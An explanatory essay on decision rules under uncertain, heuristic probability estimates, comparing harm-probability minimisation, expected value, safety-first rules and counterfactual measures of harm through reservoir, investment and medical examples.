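# Minimising the probability of harm or maximising expected value when probabilities are only heuristic estimates

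## The decision problem and what makes an estimate heuristic

Decision theory studies how to choose between actions whose outcomes are uncertain. Its standard rule is to take the action with the highest expected value, which is the sum of the values of the action's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The formal version of this rule, expected utility theory, is the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022). A different rule, which comes naturally to anyone who looks after a dam or a power station, is to take the action with the lowest probability of harm.

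Minimising the probability of harm and maximising expected value can lead to different actions even when every probability is correct. Usually, though, some of the probabilities are wrong. They come from a simulation, a simplified calculation or an expert's judgement, and no one can prove how far off they are.

### A reservoir with four options

A reservoir operator, for example, must set the water level before the rainy season. Stored water is worth money, but too much of it may flood the valley.

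| Option | Sure gain | Estimated probability of flood | Loss if it floods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the level | 0 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| Raise it slightly | 10 | 0.2% | 1,000 |
| Fill it | 40 | 2% | 1,000 |
| Rely on a new upstream barrier | 5 | 0.05% | 100,000 |

The figures are illustrative. Gains and losses are measured in the same unit, and the operator keeps the gain whether or not a flood comes. The barrier rarely fails, but a failure would release everything behind it at once, which is why the loss is much larger.

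The four rows are the actions. An outcome is a full account of how the season goes, as far as anyone cares about it; here that comes down to the gain and whether the valley floods. The harm event, H, is the set of outcomes that count as harmful. A season either falls into H or it does not, so a flood that costs 1,000 and a flood that costs 100,000 both count as one harm event. The world model is whatever supplies the probabilities, be it a hydrological simulation, a table of past floods or an engineer with forty years on the river. For each action *a* and outcome *o* it yields a number P(*o* | *a*). With v(*o*) for the value of an outcome:

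- expected value of *a* = the sum of P(*o* | *a*) × v(*o*) over all outcomes *o*
- probability of harm from *a* = the sum of P(*o* | *a*) over the outcomes *o* in H

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) divides the problem in much the same way for AI systems. It uses a world model to describe mathematically how a system affects the outside world, and a separate safety specification to define which effects are acceptable. The separation is useful for reservoirs too, because an operator can be wrong about the rain but right about what counts as a flood, or the reverse.

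The percentages in the table are estimates of true probabilities that the operator never sees. One can think of each true probability as the share of seasons that would end in a flood if the same water level and climate were repeated many times.

### Proven bounds and best guesses

An estimate is heuristic when it has no proven bound on its error. If the operator had a proof that some option floods the valley with probability at most 0.2%, the exact figure would matter less, because the true probability could be no higher. Dalrymple and colleagues rank methods of checking a system on a scale from 0 to 10, and only the higher levels give such bounds. Ad hoc testing is at level 1. At level 6, the check would eventually cover every possible input if it ran for ever, which is little help to someone with a deadline. Level 8 is the first at which a finite run comes with a measure of how much remains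 unchecked, and level 9 adds a sound upper bound on the probability of failure.

Even that bound holds only relative to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of *n* steps, a plan that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This is about 90% when ε is 0.1% and *n* is 100. The value of ε may well be a heuristic estimate itself.

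Much heuristic estimation relies on the presumption of independence. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) describe it in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. Given estimates for P(A) and P(B), and no known relation between A and B, one estimates P(A and B) as P(A) × P(B) and revises the estimate if a connection turns up. Their main example is twin primes, pairs such as 11 and 13 that differ by two. A random number up to N is prime with probability of roughly 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are treated as independent, the probability of both is 1/(ln N)², which predicts about N/(ln N)² twin pairs up to N and infinitely many overall. Mathematicians have found connections between the two events (if x is odd, so is x + 2), and the known corrections raise the predicted count by about 30%, but nobody has proved that the list of corrections is complete.

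The same reasoning fails for x and x + 1. It again predicts infinitely many prime pairs with probability 1, but the only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive integers is even. Christiano and colleagues conclude that the probabilities in such arguments account only for chance and leave out the possibility that the argument itself is missing something.

For this reason, heuristic estimates in the same paper need not be calibrated. An estimator is calibrated if a share *p* of the events to which it gives probability *p* happen. A calibrated forecaster who puts the risk of a flood at 2% on five hundred occasions sees about ten floods.

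### Counting prime factors up to 2³⁰

Christiano and colleagues wrote their paper at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a post giving one ARC researcher's own views, compares the presumption of independence with ordinary sampling in a worked example. The example asks what share of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, about 1.07 billion, have an even number of prime factors. Repeated factors count each time, so 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three. If each number scores +1 when its count is even and −1 when it is odd, and S is the average score over the range, then the share is (1 + S)/2.

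One could draw 1,000 numbers at random and factorise them. If 540 turn out even and 460 odd, the scores add up to 80, the average is 0.08, and the estimated share for the entire range is 54%. This estimate assumes that the billion unexamined numbers resemble the sample.

The alternative presumes that the scores are +1 about half the time and that one number's score gives no information about another's. Before any factorising, the estimate is therefore S = 0. Each of the thousand results changes the estimate only for the number that was factorised, and every number outside the sample keeps its default of zero. One therefore divides the 80 by 2³⁰, rather than by 1,000 as the sampler did, and the estimated share moves from 50% to about 50.000004%.

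Both presumptions are heuristic in ARC's sense, meaning they are approximations made "without necessarily having a rigorous justification". The half-and-half presumption has been proved, at least in the limit. Humphries (2011) explains in *The Distribution of Weighted Sums of the Liouville Function and Pólya's Conjecture* that the statement that the average score tends to zero is equivalent to the prime number theorem. The independence presumption has no proof, though according to the ARC post it follows from the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about the primes. Humphries makes a narrower claim, that the hypothesis is equivalent to the sum of the scores up to x growing no faster than x to the power ½ + ε, for any positive ε, which is roughly how far a long run of coin tosses strays from an even split.

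Fifty per cent is a very accurate estimate, but it is almost always slightly too high. Weisstein (2003), in *A090410*, an entry in an online catalogue of integer sequences, lists the sum of the scores at powers of ten. At one billion the sum is −25,216, which makes the true share about 49.9987%. The sum of a billion fair coin tosses, each scored +1 or −1, would typically be about 32,000 away from zero, so an error of that size could be due to chance. But the sum is negative at all twenty powers of ten from 100 to 10²¹, and Humphries proves, assuming the Riemann hypothesis and two further conjectures, that it is biased towards negative values.

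The sum's tendency to stay at or below zero has exceptions. In 1919, calculations up to 1,500 suggested to George Pólya that the sum is never positive for x ≥ 2, but the smallest exception is x = 906,150,257.

According to *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), a good estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. By that standard, anyone who knows about the lean should already have lowered the 50% a little. The ARC post goes further and claims that whenever a heuristic presumption fails, there is some argument that would correct the estimate. This belief about mathematics has not yet been proved, and it is of limited help to someone who has to act before finding the argument. Christiano and colleagues list six properties they want in a heuristic estimator and know of none that has all six. They also expect that, even with a good estimator, a valid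 argument will sometimes move an estimate further from the truth.

### Four kinds of error

Random noise is the variation in an estimate from one set of random draws to the next. Another thousand draws may give an estimate of 48% instead of 54%. Taking a hundred times as many draws reduces the noise to about a tenth.

Constant bias is an error in the same direction every time, so repeating the estimate does not reduce it. Its effect depends on how the operator uses the numbers. If every flood probability in the table were a third of its true value, the four options would still be ranked correctly from safest to riskiest, but any comparison of flood risk with money or with a fixed limit would understate the risk.

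Porcedda (2026), in *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, measured both scatter and lean in Jev, a commercial AI model that returns probabilities instead of text. Porcedda constructed 92 problems with known exact probabilities, wrote them out in 365 versions, and ran each version ten times because the outputs varied from run to run. Averaging the ten runs removed much of the scatter, but a lean remained. When the question was a choice between True and False, the probability for True tended to be too high, and the average distance from the right answer was 0.236. In another of Jev's answer formats, the average distance for the same problems was 0.082. Porcedda could detect the lean and fit a correction for it by comparing Jev's outputs with the exact probabilities, which the reservoir operator doesn't have.

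A wrong model is worse, because the error may not show in the numbers. Suppose the barrier has two gates. The main gate jams one season in a hundred and the backup fails one time in twenty, so the operator multiplies 1% by 5% to get the 0.05% in the table. Engineers combine failure rates this way in fault trees when the failures are independent. But if the debris that jams the main gate also jams the backup, both could fail together in as many as 1% of seasons, twenty times the estimate. Somebody has to notice this connection, as with x and x + 1.

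Choosing between options can also introduce bias, even when the noise in each estimate is unbiased, because the option that looks best will tend to be one whose estimate is too favourable. Smith and Winkler (2006) analysed this effect for estimates of value in *The Optimizer's Curse*. A related danger arises if developers train a system against an estimate of its own risk, as ARC hopes to do.

### Worst-case rules

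One way to handle such shaky probabilities is to use a worst-case rule, which judges each action by its worst result over a set of possibilities, however likely that result is. The simplest version, maximin over outcomes, selects the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Every option at the reservoir can end in a flood. Counting the sure gain, the worst outcomes are −1,000 for holding the level, −990 for raising it slightly, −960 for filling it and −99,995 for the barrier. Maximin therefore selects filling the reservoir, even though this option has the highest flood probability in the table, because the rule does not use probabilities.

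A more careful version keeps probabilities but uses a set of world models, each with its own probability distribution. Gilboa and Schmeidler gave axioms for it in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*. The decision-maker computes each action's expected utility under every distribution in the set and chooses the action whose lowest expected utility is highest. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* pairs this rule with a stricter test, on which one action ranks at least as high as another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every distribution. The stricter test can leave two actions unranked, while the maxmin rule can always rank them. There are other criteria, and Troffaes (2018) works through half a dozen in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*. The maxmin rule's results depend heavily on the size of the set, since the rule is ordinary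 expected value when the set contains one distribution and becomes maximin over outcomes when it contains every conceivable distribution.

Porcedda gives an example in which one output supports three different actions. A program must act as if a proposition is true, act as if it is false, or defer to a slower or human procedure. The loss is 100 for a wrong action, 45 for deferring and 0 for a right action. Jev's output for "true" is 0.632.

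| How one reads the output | Loss: act as if true | Loss: act as if false | Loss: defer | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.632, as it stands | 36.8 | 63.2 | 45 | Act as if true |
| 0.400, after correcting the bias | 60.0 | 40.0 | 45 | Act as if false |
| Anywhere from 0.400 to 0.767, worst case | 60.0 | 76.7 | 45 | Defer |

The first two rows hold expected losses, and the third holds the worst expected loss over the interval. The interval comes from a conjecture about what the True-or-False format leaves out. On Porcedda's account there are three shares, 0.400 for true, 0.233 for false and 0.367 for uncertain. Dropping the uncertain share and rescaling the other two gives "true" a probability of 0.400/0.633, the original 0.632. If the uncertain share is kept, the probability of "true" could be anything from 0.400, if none of that share belongs to "true", to 0.767, if all of it does.

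The case is hypothetical, and the correction warrants some caution. Porcedda fitted and scored it on the same set of problems, and offers the three shares as a description of Jev's behaviour, without claiming proof that anything inside the model corresponds to them. But the arithmetic holds for any source of probabilities, and whoever uses the number has to decide how to interpret it before applying any decision rule.

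The third row's apparently prudent approach is only as reliable as its interval. An operator who put the barrier's failure probability between 0.02% and 0.1% would feel well covered but would still miss the 1% that comes from debris in both gates. Dalrymple and colleagues consider the objection that the world may be too complex to model accurately. They reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world that could be false. Both points seem right as reasons not to abandon models, but they do not supply a set of possibilities that anyone can trust to contain the truth.

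Widening the set, the obvious response, can make the model's output irrelevant to the decision. In Porcedda's example, any interval wider than 0.45 leads to deferral, wherever it lies. The top level of Dalrymple and colleagues' scale for world models requires a specification to hold in all possible worlds. They can imagine that degree of rigour for a system's sensors, but not for social phenomena. The reservoir operator is worse placed than Porcedda's program, which can defer at a known loss. Holding the level is itself one of the operator's four gambles, and a rule that permits an action only if no world in a very wide set ends in a flood forbids all four.

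## The two rules and how they are related

One rule chooses the action *a* with the highest expected value, and the other chooses the action with the lowest probability of harm, P(H | *a*). The second rule is a special case of maximising expected utility, even though P(H | *a*) includes no values. A utility is a number for how much an outcome counts in the decision, and it need not match the outcome's value in money. Minimising the probability of harm is the same as maximising expected utility when the utility u(*o*) is 0 for every outcome in H and 1 for every other outcome.

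1. The expected utility of *a* is the sum of P(*o* | *a*) × u(*o*) over all outcomes.
2. Outcomes in H add nothing to this sum and the others add their full probability, so it equals 1 − P(H | *a*).
3. The action with the highest expected utility is therefore the action with the lowest P(H | *a*).

An operator who minimises the probability of a flood also follows the basic slogan of expected utility theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives as "choose the act with the highest expected utility". This operator and one who maximises expected value both take expectations, but they assign different utilities to the outcomes.

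*Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions* (Bordley and LiCalzi, 2000) describes a standard way to measure the utility of an outcome *x*. A person compares getting *x* for certain with a gamble that gives the best possible outcome with probability *p* and the worst otherwise. The utility of *x* is the *p* at which the person is indifferent between the two. At the reservoir, the best outcome is a gain of 40 and the worst is a failed barrier, at −99,995. An operator who takes these values at face value gives an ordinary flood, at −1,000, a utility of about 0.99, because it is only about 1% of the way from the best outcome to the worst. An operator who minimises the probability of a flood gives it a utility of 0, the same as the failed barrier.

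### Four rules, four options

The reservoir table from the previous section yields these figures:

| Option | Expected value | Probability of flood | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the level | −1 | 0.1% | 1 |
| Raise it slightly | 8 | 0.2% | 2 |
| Fill it | 20 | 2% | 20 |
| Rely on the barrier | −45 | 0.05% | 50 |

Four reasonable-sounding rules lead to four different actions, even when everyone accepts the numbers in the table. Filling has the highest expected value, at 40 − 2% × 1,000 = 20. The barrier has the lowest probability of a flood. Holding the level has the lowest expected loss, which is the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. If the operator instead maximises expected value under a risk cap of 0.5%, filling is excluded and the slight rise is the best remaining action.

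Arzac (1974), in *Utility Analysis of Chance-Constrained Portfolio Selection*, cites a result from Harry Markowitz, a founder of portfolio theory, that helps to put these choices on one scale. If investors care only about their expected wealth and their probability of ruin, and also accept the axioms of expected utility theory, they must maximise expected wealth minus a fixed penalty times the probability of ruin. For the reservoir, this means adding a penalty *k* for any flood, on top of what the flood costs. The operator sets *k* by judging how bad a flood is in itself. If *k* is below about 667, the operator should still fill the reservoir. Between 667 and 9,000 the slight rise is best, between 9,000 and 88,000 holding is best, and above 88,000 the barrier is best.

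Arzac points out that under a fixed risk cap, no amount of extra wealth can compensate for a small increase in risk beyond the limit. This contradicts the continuity and independence axioms of expected utility theory, so no utility function can represent the cap in general. In this table, the cap leads to the same choice as any penalty between 667 and 9,000 only by coincidence.

### Roy's safety-first rule

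Minimising the probability of harm entered economics through A. D. Roy's paper *Safety First and the Holding of Assets* (*Econometrica*, 1952). Before that year, according to *Comment: "Safety First–An Expected Utility Principle"*, no analytical theory satisfactorily explained why investors spread their money over many assets. Markowitz and Roy each supplied one. Markowitz's investor maximises expected utility, whereas Roy's minimises the probability of disaster in order to survive economically.

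Disaster here means ending up with less than some survival level *d*. Arzac, referring to Roy, explains *d* as the level below which investors must drastically change how they live or operate, as in a bankruptcy. Chiu, Wong and Zhao, in *Dynamic Safety First Expected Utility Model*, describe Roy's rule as minimising the probability of disaster only among portfolios whose expected final wealth is at least *d*.

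To apply the rule directly, an investor needs the whole probability distribution of each portfolio's results, or at least the part below *d*. Investors may have little more than a mean *m* and a standard deviation σ. The rule became usable, as Jansen and colleagues (2000) explain in *Portfolio selection with limited downside risk*, through Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance. The inequality limits the probability of a result at least *t* standard deviations from the mean to 1/*t*². A disaster is a result at least *m* − *d* below the mean, or (*m* − *d*)/σ standard deviations, so:

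P(disaster) ≤ σ²/(*m* − *d*)²

The investor then chooses the portfolio that minimises this upper limit, which is the one with the highest (*m* − *d*)/σ. If returns are normally distributed, this choice also minimises the exact probability of disaster. If *d* is the return on a riskless asset, the ratio is the Sharpe ratio, a common measure of return per unit of risk. *Safety Third* (Pav, 2015) adapts Roy's criterion to returns that are not normal and recovers the Sharpe ratio when they are.

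Roy's approximation reverses the choice in the reservoir example. Suppose the disaster level is −500, so that any flood is a disaster and no dry season is. Holding the level has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of about 32. Disaster is then nearly 16 standard deviations away, and the upper limit on its probability is 0.4%. The limit is 0.8% for the slight rise and 7% for filling. For the barrier, the standard deviation is about 2,240 and the formula gives more than 2,000%, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 100%. Ranking the options by Chebyshev's inequality therefore puts holding the level first and the barrier last, although the barrier has the lowest actual probability of disaster.

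This happens because the variance depends on the size of the loss. The approximation therefore restores some of the information that the exact rule leaves out. Variance is not a very sensible way to do this, since a small chance of an enormous gain would also raise it and make an option look dangerous. The inequality is also a proven bound only when the mean and variance are known, so if they are heuristic estimates, the result is a heuristic estimate too.

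A decade later, Charnes and Cooper brought a similar objective into operations research, the mathematics of planning. *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints* (1963) covers planning problems with random data, in which a plan may break its constraints with at most a stated probability. A planner can maximise expected value (the "E model"), minimise variance (the "V model") or, in what became known as the P model, maximise the probability of reaching a result the planner considers satisfactory. Charnes and Cooper aimed to turn these problems into equivalent ones without random quantities, which can be solved by standard methods. Maximising (*m* − *d*)/σ for normally distributed returns is a simple example of such an equivalent problem.

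They connected the P model with Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, but the two are not quite the same. As Bordley and LiCalzi describe it, Simon's decision-maker sets a target and takes the first action that meets it. A planner using the P model keeps looking for the action most likely to meet the target.

### Utility as the probability of reaching a target

The three-line proof above expressed a harm probability as an expected utility. *Expected Utility Without Utility* (Castagnoli and Li Calzi, 1996) shows the reverse, that any bounded expected utility is the probability of doing at least as well as some uncertain target. The argument is as follows for a utility function U that increases with the result *x*.

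1. Rescale U so that it is 0 at the worst result and 1 at the best. This changes none of the choices.
2. A function that rises from 0 to 1 can also describe a random quantity. Let T be a random target that lies at or below *x* with probability U(*x*).
3. If T is independent of the action's result X, the expected utility of X is the average of P(T ≤ *x*) over the possible results, which is P(X ≥ T).

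For an operator who maximises plain expected value, U is a straight line, and the target is equally likely to lie anywhere between −99,995 and 40. The probability of missing it is 0.020% for filling, 0.032% for the slight rise, 0.041% for holding and 0.085% for the barrier, so options with higher expected values are less likely to miss. An operator who minimises the probability of a flood has a fixed target, such as finishing the season at 0 or better. Both operators minimise the probability of missing a target, but they differ in how certain they are of what the target is.

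Castagnoli and Li Calzi offer this as one of three ways to understand the target, in which a person would like to use a "probability-of-ruin" rule but does not know the right threshold, and so averages over the possible ones. They admit that none of the three fully convinces them, but this one explains risk aversion neatly. A risk-averse person's utility function flattens as results improve, which corresponds to a target that is more likely to be low than high, so avoiding very bad results matters more than improving good ones.

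The utility function must be bounded for this to work, since a probability cannot exceed 1. Castagnoli and Li Calzi consider this a minor restriction. With an unbounded function, some gambles have infinite expected utility, and the person's preferences can no longer rank every pair of gambles. They add that any realistic range of prizes has limits, and the function is bounded within them anyway.

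Bordley and LiCalzi derive the same equivalence from Leonard Savage's axioms, which, unlike the earlier derivation, do not take the probabilities as given. If a person's choices obey these axioms, nobody can tell from them whether the person is maximising expected utility or the probability of meeting an uncertain target. The independence condition in step 3 still matters. In one of their examples, an investor earns the same nominal return whether inflation is high or low. If the target is a standard of living, the return is more likely to meet it when inflation is low, so the target is not independent of the state of the world and an ordinary utility function of the return is inadequate. The investor can instead set a separate target for each level of inflation.

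This equivalence makes it hard to defend the harm rule by saying that one ought to minimise the probability of failure, because every bounded expected-utility maximiser does that for some target. Anyone who prefers the harm rule has to defend its particular target, which sharply separates outcomes in H from those outside it and makes no distinctions within either group.

### The size of the harm

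Over 2,000 seasons, holding the level would lead to about two floods and a total loss of 2,000. The barrier would fail about once, at a loss of 100,000, and its extra gain of 5 a season would offset only 10,000 of that. The harm rule still favours the barrier, and would even if the loss from a failure were a hundred million.

Because the harm rule ignores how severe a harm would be, it can also recommend reckless choices. Suppose a flood is already 99% certain, and an emergency plan would lower this to 98% but make any flood a hundred times worse. The harm rule recommends the plan. Arzac notes a related effect under Markowitz's function, where investors who start below their survival level seek out risk. He thinks this may be reasonable for people trying to reach a minimum level of subsistence, and cites research on Pakistani farmers and American oil wildcatters in support. It seems much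 less reasonable for people who are below their survival level but still have a great deal to lose.

The obvious fix is to distinguish several grades of harm. If losses of 50,000 or more form their own grade, the operator can first minimise the probability of such a loss and then, among the options that tie, minimise the probability of any flood. The first step rules out the barrier and the second selects holding the level, which seems a better choice for a cautious operator.

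Ranking the grades strictly in this way has the drawback that the smallest probability of a severe loss outweighs any probability of a moderate one. An option with a one-in-a-billion chance of losing 50,000 would rank below an option that floods the valley every other year and loses 1,000 each time. Giving each grade a weight and minimising the weighted sum of the probabilities avoids this. But the weights are then utilities, and with enough grades the sum becomes the expected loss, which is the probability that the loss exceeds each level, added up over all levels. For the barrier, this probability is 0.05% at every level up to 100,000, so the sum is 50. For holding, it is 0.1% at every level up to 1,000, so the sum is 1. These are the expected losses in the table. A harm rule with grades is therefore a coarse version of minimising expected loss, and I see no reason to keep it coarse except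 that people may find it easier to agree on a few grades than on a full scale of losses.

### Benefits as a tie-breaker

Benefits do not affect how the harm rule ranks options. If two ways of holding the level carried the same flood risk but one earned the operator 3 more every season, the rule would rank them equally. Jansen and colleagues report two similar complaints about Roy's criterion. It fails to rank some risky assets even though one is plainly better than the other. It also becomes trivial when the survival level is below the riskless return, because an investor who puts everything into the riskless asset cannot fall below that level, so no other portfolio can do better under the criterion.

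A natural reply is to compare benefits only when options have the same probability of harm. Such rules are called lexicographic because they work like dictionary order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. Roumasset (2023), in *Lexicographic Ordering and Loss Aversion among Low-Income Farmers*, proposes "lexicographic safety first" as a more realistic account of how farmers decide than expected utility theory. People may not follow any pure safety-first rule, though. Chiu and colleagues cite experiments by Levy and Levy in which safety first was important in people's choices but could not fully explain them.

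As a rule for how people should choose, the tie-breaking version violates the continuity axiom, which requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, a gamble between A and C is better than B as long as the chance of C is small enough. Let A be a dry season with a gain of 40, B a dry season with no gain, and C a flood.

1. The rule ranks A above B, since neither involves a flood and A pays more. It ranks B above C, since only C involves a flood.
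2. A gamble that gives C with probability ε and A otherwise has a flood probability of ε, while B has a flood probability of 0. The rule therefore ranks B above the gamble for every ε greater than 0.
3. No chance of C is small enough, so continuity fails.

No utility function can reproduce this ranking. The gamble's expected utility is (1 − ε) × u(A) + ε × u(C), which approaches u(A) as ε shrinks and so exceeds u(B) once ε is small enough. The plain harm rule does not have this problem, because it rates A and B equal. The tie-breaking rule is the limiting case of Markowitz's function as the penalty for a flood grows without limit.

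A defender could give up continuity and say that safety comes before any gain. But if ε were one in a trillion, the operator would then refuse a gain of 40 to avoid an expected loss of a billionth. The tie-breaker would also rarely apply, since two options seldom have exactly the same estimated probability of harm. At the reservoir no two do, so the operator would still rely on the barrier.

### When every harm is equally bad

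The harm rule is easier to defend when the outcomes in H are equally bad. Ruin and extinction are the usual examples. If nothing worse can follow them, the rule loses no information by treating all harms alike.

Suppose every flood at the reservoir, including one from a failed barrier, causes the same loss K. Maximising expected value then favours filling when K is below about 1,667, the slight rise when K is between 1,667 and 3,333, and the barrier when K is above 3,333. In that last range the two rules agree, so an operator whom a flood would ruin could simply minimise the probability of harm and make the same choice.

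However, the agreement between the two rules depends on the options available. Suppose a fifth option lowers the flood probability from the barrier's 0.05% to 0.049% and costs 1,000 more than the barrier. Under the harm rule it is better than the barrier whatever the value of K, but it has a higher expected value only if K exceeds 100 million. When all harms are equal, the harm rule's disregard for their severity no longer matters, but the rule still ignores differences in value between seasons without a flood.

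Suppose ruin has a utility of 0 and every other outcome has a utility between 1 − δ and 1. The harm rule then loses at most δ of expected utility compared with the best available action. It is certain to choose the best action if the safest option's probability of ruin is more than δ below every other option's. If δ is 0.001, for example, a gap of more than 0.1 percentage points is enough. When the gap is smaller, differences in benefits can make a riskier option better.

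Expected utility theory limits what one may give up to avoid a catastrophe. Ayres and Sandilya (1986), in *Catastrophe avoidance and risk aversion*, calculate the largest share of utility that a maximiser would sacrifice, and find that it is proportional to the catastrophe's probability. In the simplest case, catastrophe has a utility of 0 and normal life a utility of 1. Removing a 0.1% risk entirely raises expected utility from 0.999 to 1, so it is worth at most a thousandth of what one has. Ayres and Sandilya regard this as a problem, since it makes protection against catastrophe look like a poor investment. But the limit depends on the utility given to the catastrophe. If that were −99 on the same scale, removing the 0.1% risk would be worth up to a tenth of what one has. The harm rule sets no limit, so someone following it would give up nearly everything short of ruin for any reduction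 in the risk.

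## What counts as harm, and compared with what

So far, the harm event H in the reservoir example has been any flood in the valley. But in a very wet year the valley might flood whatever the reservoir's water level, and many people would then hesitate to say that the operator had harmed anyone. The harm rule's advice depends on whether H includes such floods.

Harm can mean a bad outcome, such as a flood or a death, whatever its cause. It can also mean an outcome worse than the one that would otherwise have happened, which is called counterfactual harm, or a shortfall from some default level, such as normal health.

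A medical example in *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) shows how the first two meanings differ. A disease kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom then die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20% through an allergic reaction. Either way, 80% survive, so a rule that counts deaths rates the treatments equally. According to Richens and colleagues, doctors systematically favour Treatment 1, because it kills nobody who would have lived without it.

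### Harm compared with a default action

Richens and colleagues measure harm against a default action, such as giving no treatment. Suppose that action *a* has led to outcome *o*, and let *o*\* be an outcome that the default action might have produced instead. Then:

harm = the sum of P(*o*\* | *a*, *o*) × max{0, u(*o*\*) − u(*o*)} over all *o*\*

Here P(*o*\* | *a*, *o*) is the probability that the default would have led to *o*\*, given that *a* in fact led to *o*. Because of the max, only cases where the default would have been better add to the harm. Benefit has the same formula with the two utilities swapped. To judge an action in advance, one averages its harm over its possible outcomes.

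If survival has a utility of 1 and death 0, the expected harm of a treatment is the probability that a patient dies under it but would have lived without it. In the example, three independent traits determine whether a patient survives. Half the patients are robust, meaning they would recover untreated, 40% are resistant to Treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to Treatment 2. Under Treatment 1, only patients who are resistant and not robust die. They would have died untreated too, so its expected harm is 0. Treatment 2 kills everyone who is allergic, including robust patients who would have lived without it, so its expected harm is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

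Richens and colleagues then prove that an action's expected utility, minus that of the default, equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm. For any one patient, the difference between the two utilities is either a gain, which counts as benefit, or a loss, which counts as harm. Averaging over patients gives the theorem. Treatment 1 has a benefit of 0.3 and no harm, while Treatment 2 has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1, so both raise the survival rate by 0.3 compared with no treatment.

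Someone who maximises expected utility is therefore indifferent to harm, in the sense that they accept any increase in harm that comes with an equal increase in benefit. They still care about deaths, but not about whether the doctor or the disease caused them. The proposed remedy is to maximise expected utility minus λ times expected harm, where λ is the agent's harm aversion. The agent then accepts an extra unit of harm only if it brings at least 1 + λ units of benefit. Treatment 1 scores 0.8 and Treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so Treatment 1 scores higher for any positive λ. Assigning each outcome a utility of 0 or 1 could not produce this preference, because the two treatments lead to the same outcomes with the same probabilities.

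### An investment and a drug dose

Richens and colleagues use an investor called Alice to show how harm aversion differs from ordinary risk aversion. She has put $80 into the stock market and expects a normally distributed return with a mean and standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by anything up to 20, make a trade that is certain to add $10, or cancel the investment and return the $80. The default is to leave the investment alone.

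An assistant that maximises expected return multiplies the investment by 20. One that subtracts a penalty for variance enlarges the investment if the penalty is small and cancels it if the penalty is large. It never makes the clever trade, which would leave Alice $10 better off whatever the market did. The trade keeps all the variance of her original bet, and the assistant penalises the trade as if the trade had created that variance.

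The harm-averse assistant takes the certain $10 when λ is above about 12. Below that, it multiplies the investment by 20. At λ = 10, the assistant weighs harm eleven times as heavily as benefit but still makes a bet that leaves Alice worse off about 16% of the time. An assistant that minimised the probability of counterfactual harm would never make that bet.

Richens and colleagues also apply their method to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, using a model from a meta-analysis of randomised trials to predict the improvement in symptoms at each dose. Harm here means doing worse than one would have done without the drug. The best dose is 19.3 mg a day when λ is 0 and 17.3 mg when λ is 100. Near the dose that gives the most improvement, extra milligrams add very little benefit and a good deal of harm, so a lower dose can reduce the expected harm by 90% while giving up only 2% of the drug's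 effect.

### Harm as a shortfall from a default level

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, replace the default action with a default utility *d*, the level a person can reasonably expect. If an action caused outcome *o*, and an alternative would have led to *o*′, the harm relative to that alternative is:

max{0, min(*d*, u(*o*′)) − u(*o*)}

The harm of the action is the largest such figure across the alternatives. In one of their examples, a waiter expects a 20% tip on a $100 bill. A customer who has only $5 and gives all of it does no harm, since no alternative would have been better for the waiter. A customer with $30 does no harm by tipping $20, although tipping $30 would maximise the waiter's utility.

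The choice of *d* can reverse a decision. A doctor can prescribe medication, which keeps a patient stable at a utility of 0.5, or operate. Surgery restores full health, with a utility of 1, unless the patient dies, which has a utility of 0. With an illustrative 5% risk of death:

| | Medication | Surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Expected harm if the default is full health (1) | 0.5 | 0.05 |
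| Expected harm if the default is stable illness (0.5) | 0 | 0.025 |

Beckers and colleagues think the lower default is reasonable for a patient who has grown used to the medication. They may be right, but the probabilities and utilities are the same in both rows, so someone who minimises expected harm chooses between operating and prescribing based on what the patient has come to expect.

The weight given to small probabilities can have the same effect. In another of their examples, a carmaker must decide whether its driverless cars should travel at the speed limit or at 80% of it. The risk of a fatal crash is one in a million per trip at the limit and half that at the slower speed. A fast, safe trip has a utility of 1, a slow, safe trip 0.9 and a fatal crash −1,000,000. With a default of 1, the expected harm is about 0.5 at the limit and 0.1 at the slower speed. But most people prefer to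 drive at the limit even when they know these figures. To match this preference, Beckers and colleagues let the decision-maker weight the probabilities and set the weight of a one-in-two-million risk to zero. The expected harm then falls to 0 at the limit and stays at 0.1 at the slower speed, so driving at the limit becomes less harmful.

That may describe drivers accurately. As advice to a carmaker it is much weaker, because the deaths still happen.

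### When doing nothing counts as safe

Beckers and colleagues also recalculate the harm of Treatments 1 and 2, taking a cure as the default level. They compare each action with every alternative, whereas Richens and colleagues compare it only with giving no treatment.

| Action | Probability of death | Harm compared with no treatment | Harm compared with all alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50% | 0% | 46% |
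| Treatment 1 | 20% | 0% | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 20% | 10% | 20% |

In the last column, Treatment 1 harms the patients who die under it but would have survived Treatment 2 (20% × 80% = 16%). Treatment 2 harms everyone it kills, even those the disease would have killed anyway, because the treatment caused their deaths. The 46% comes from applying the same calculation to untreated patients. Half of them die, and 92% of those would have survived at least one of the treatments.

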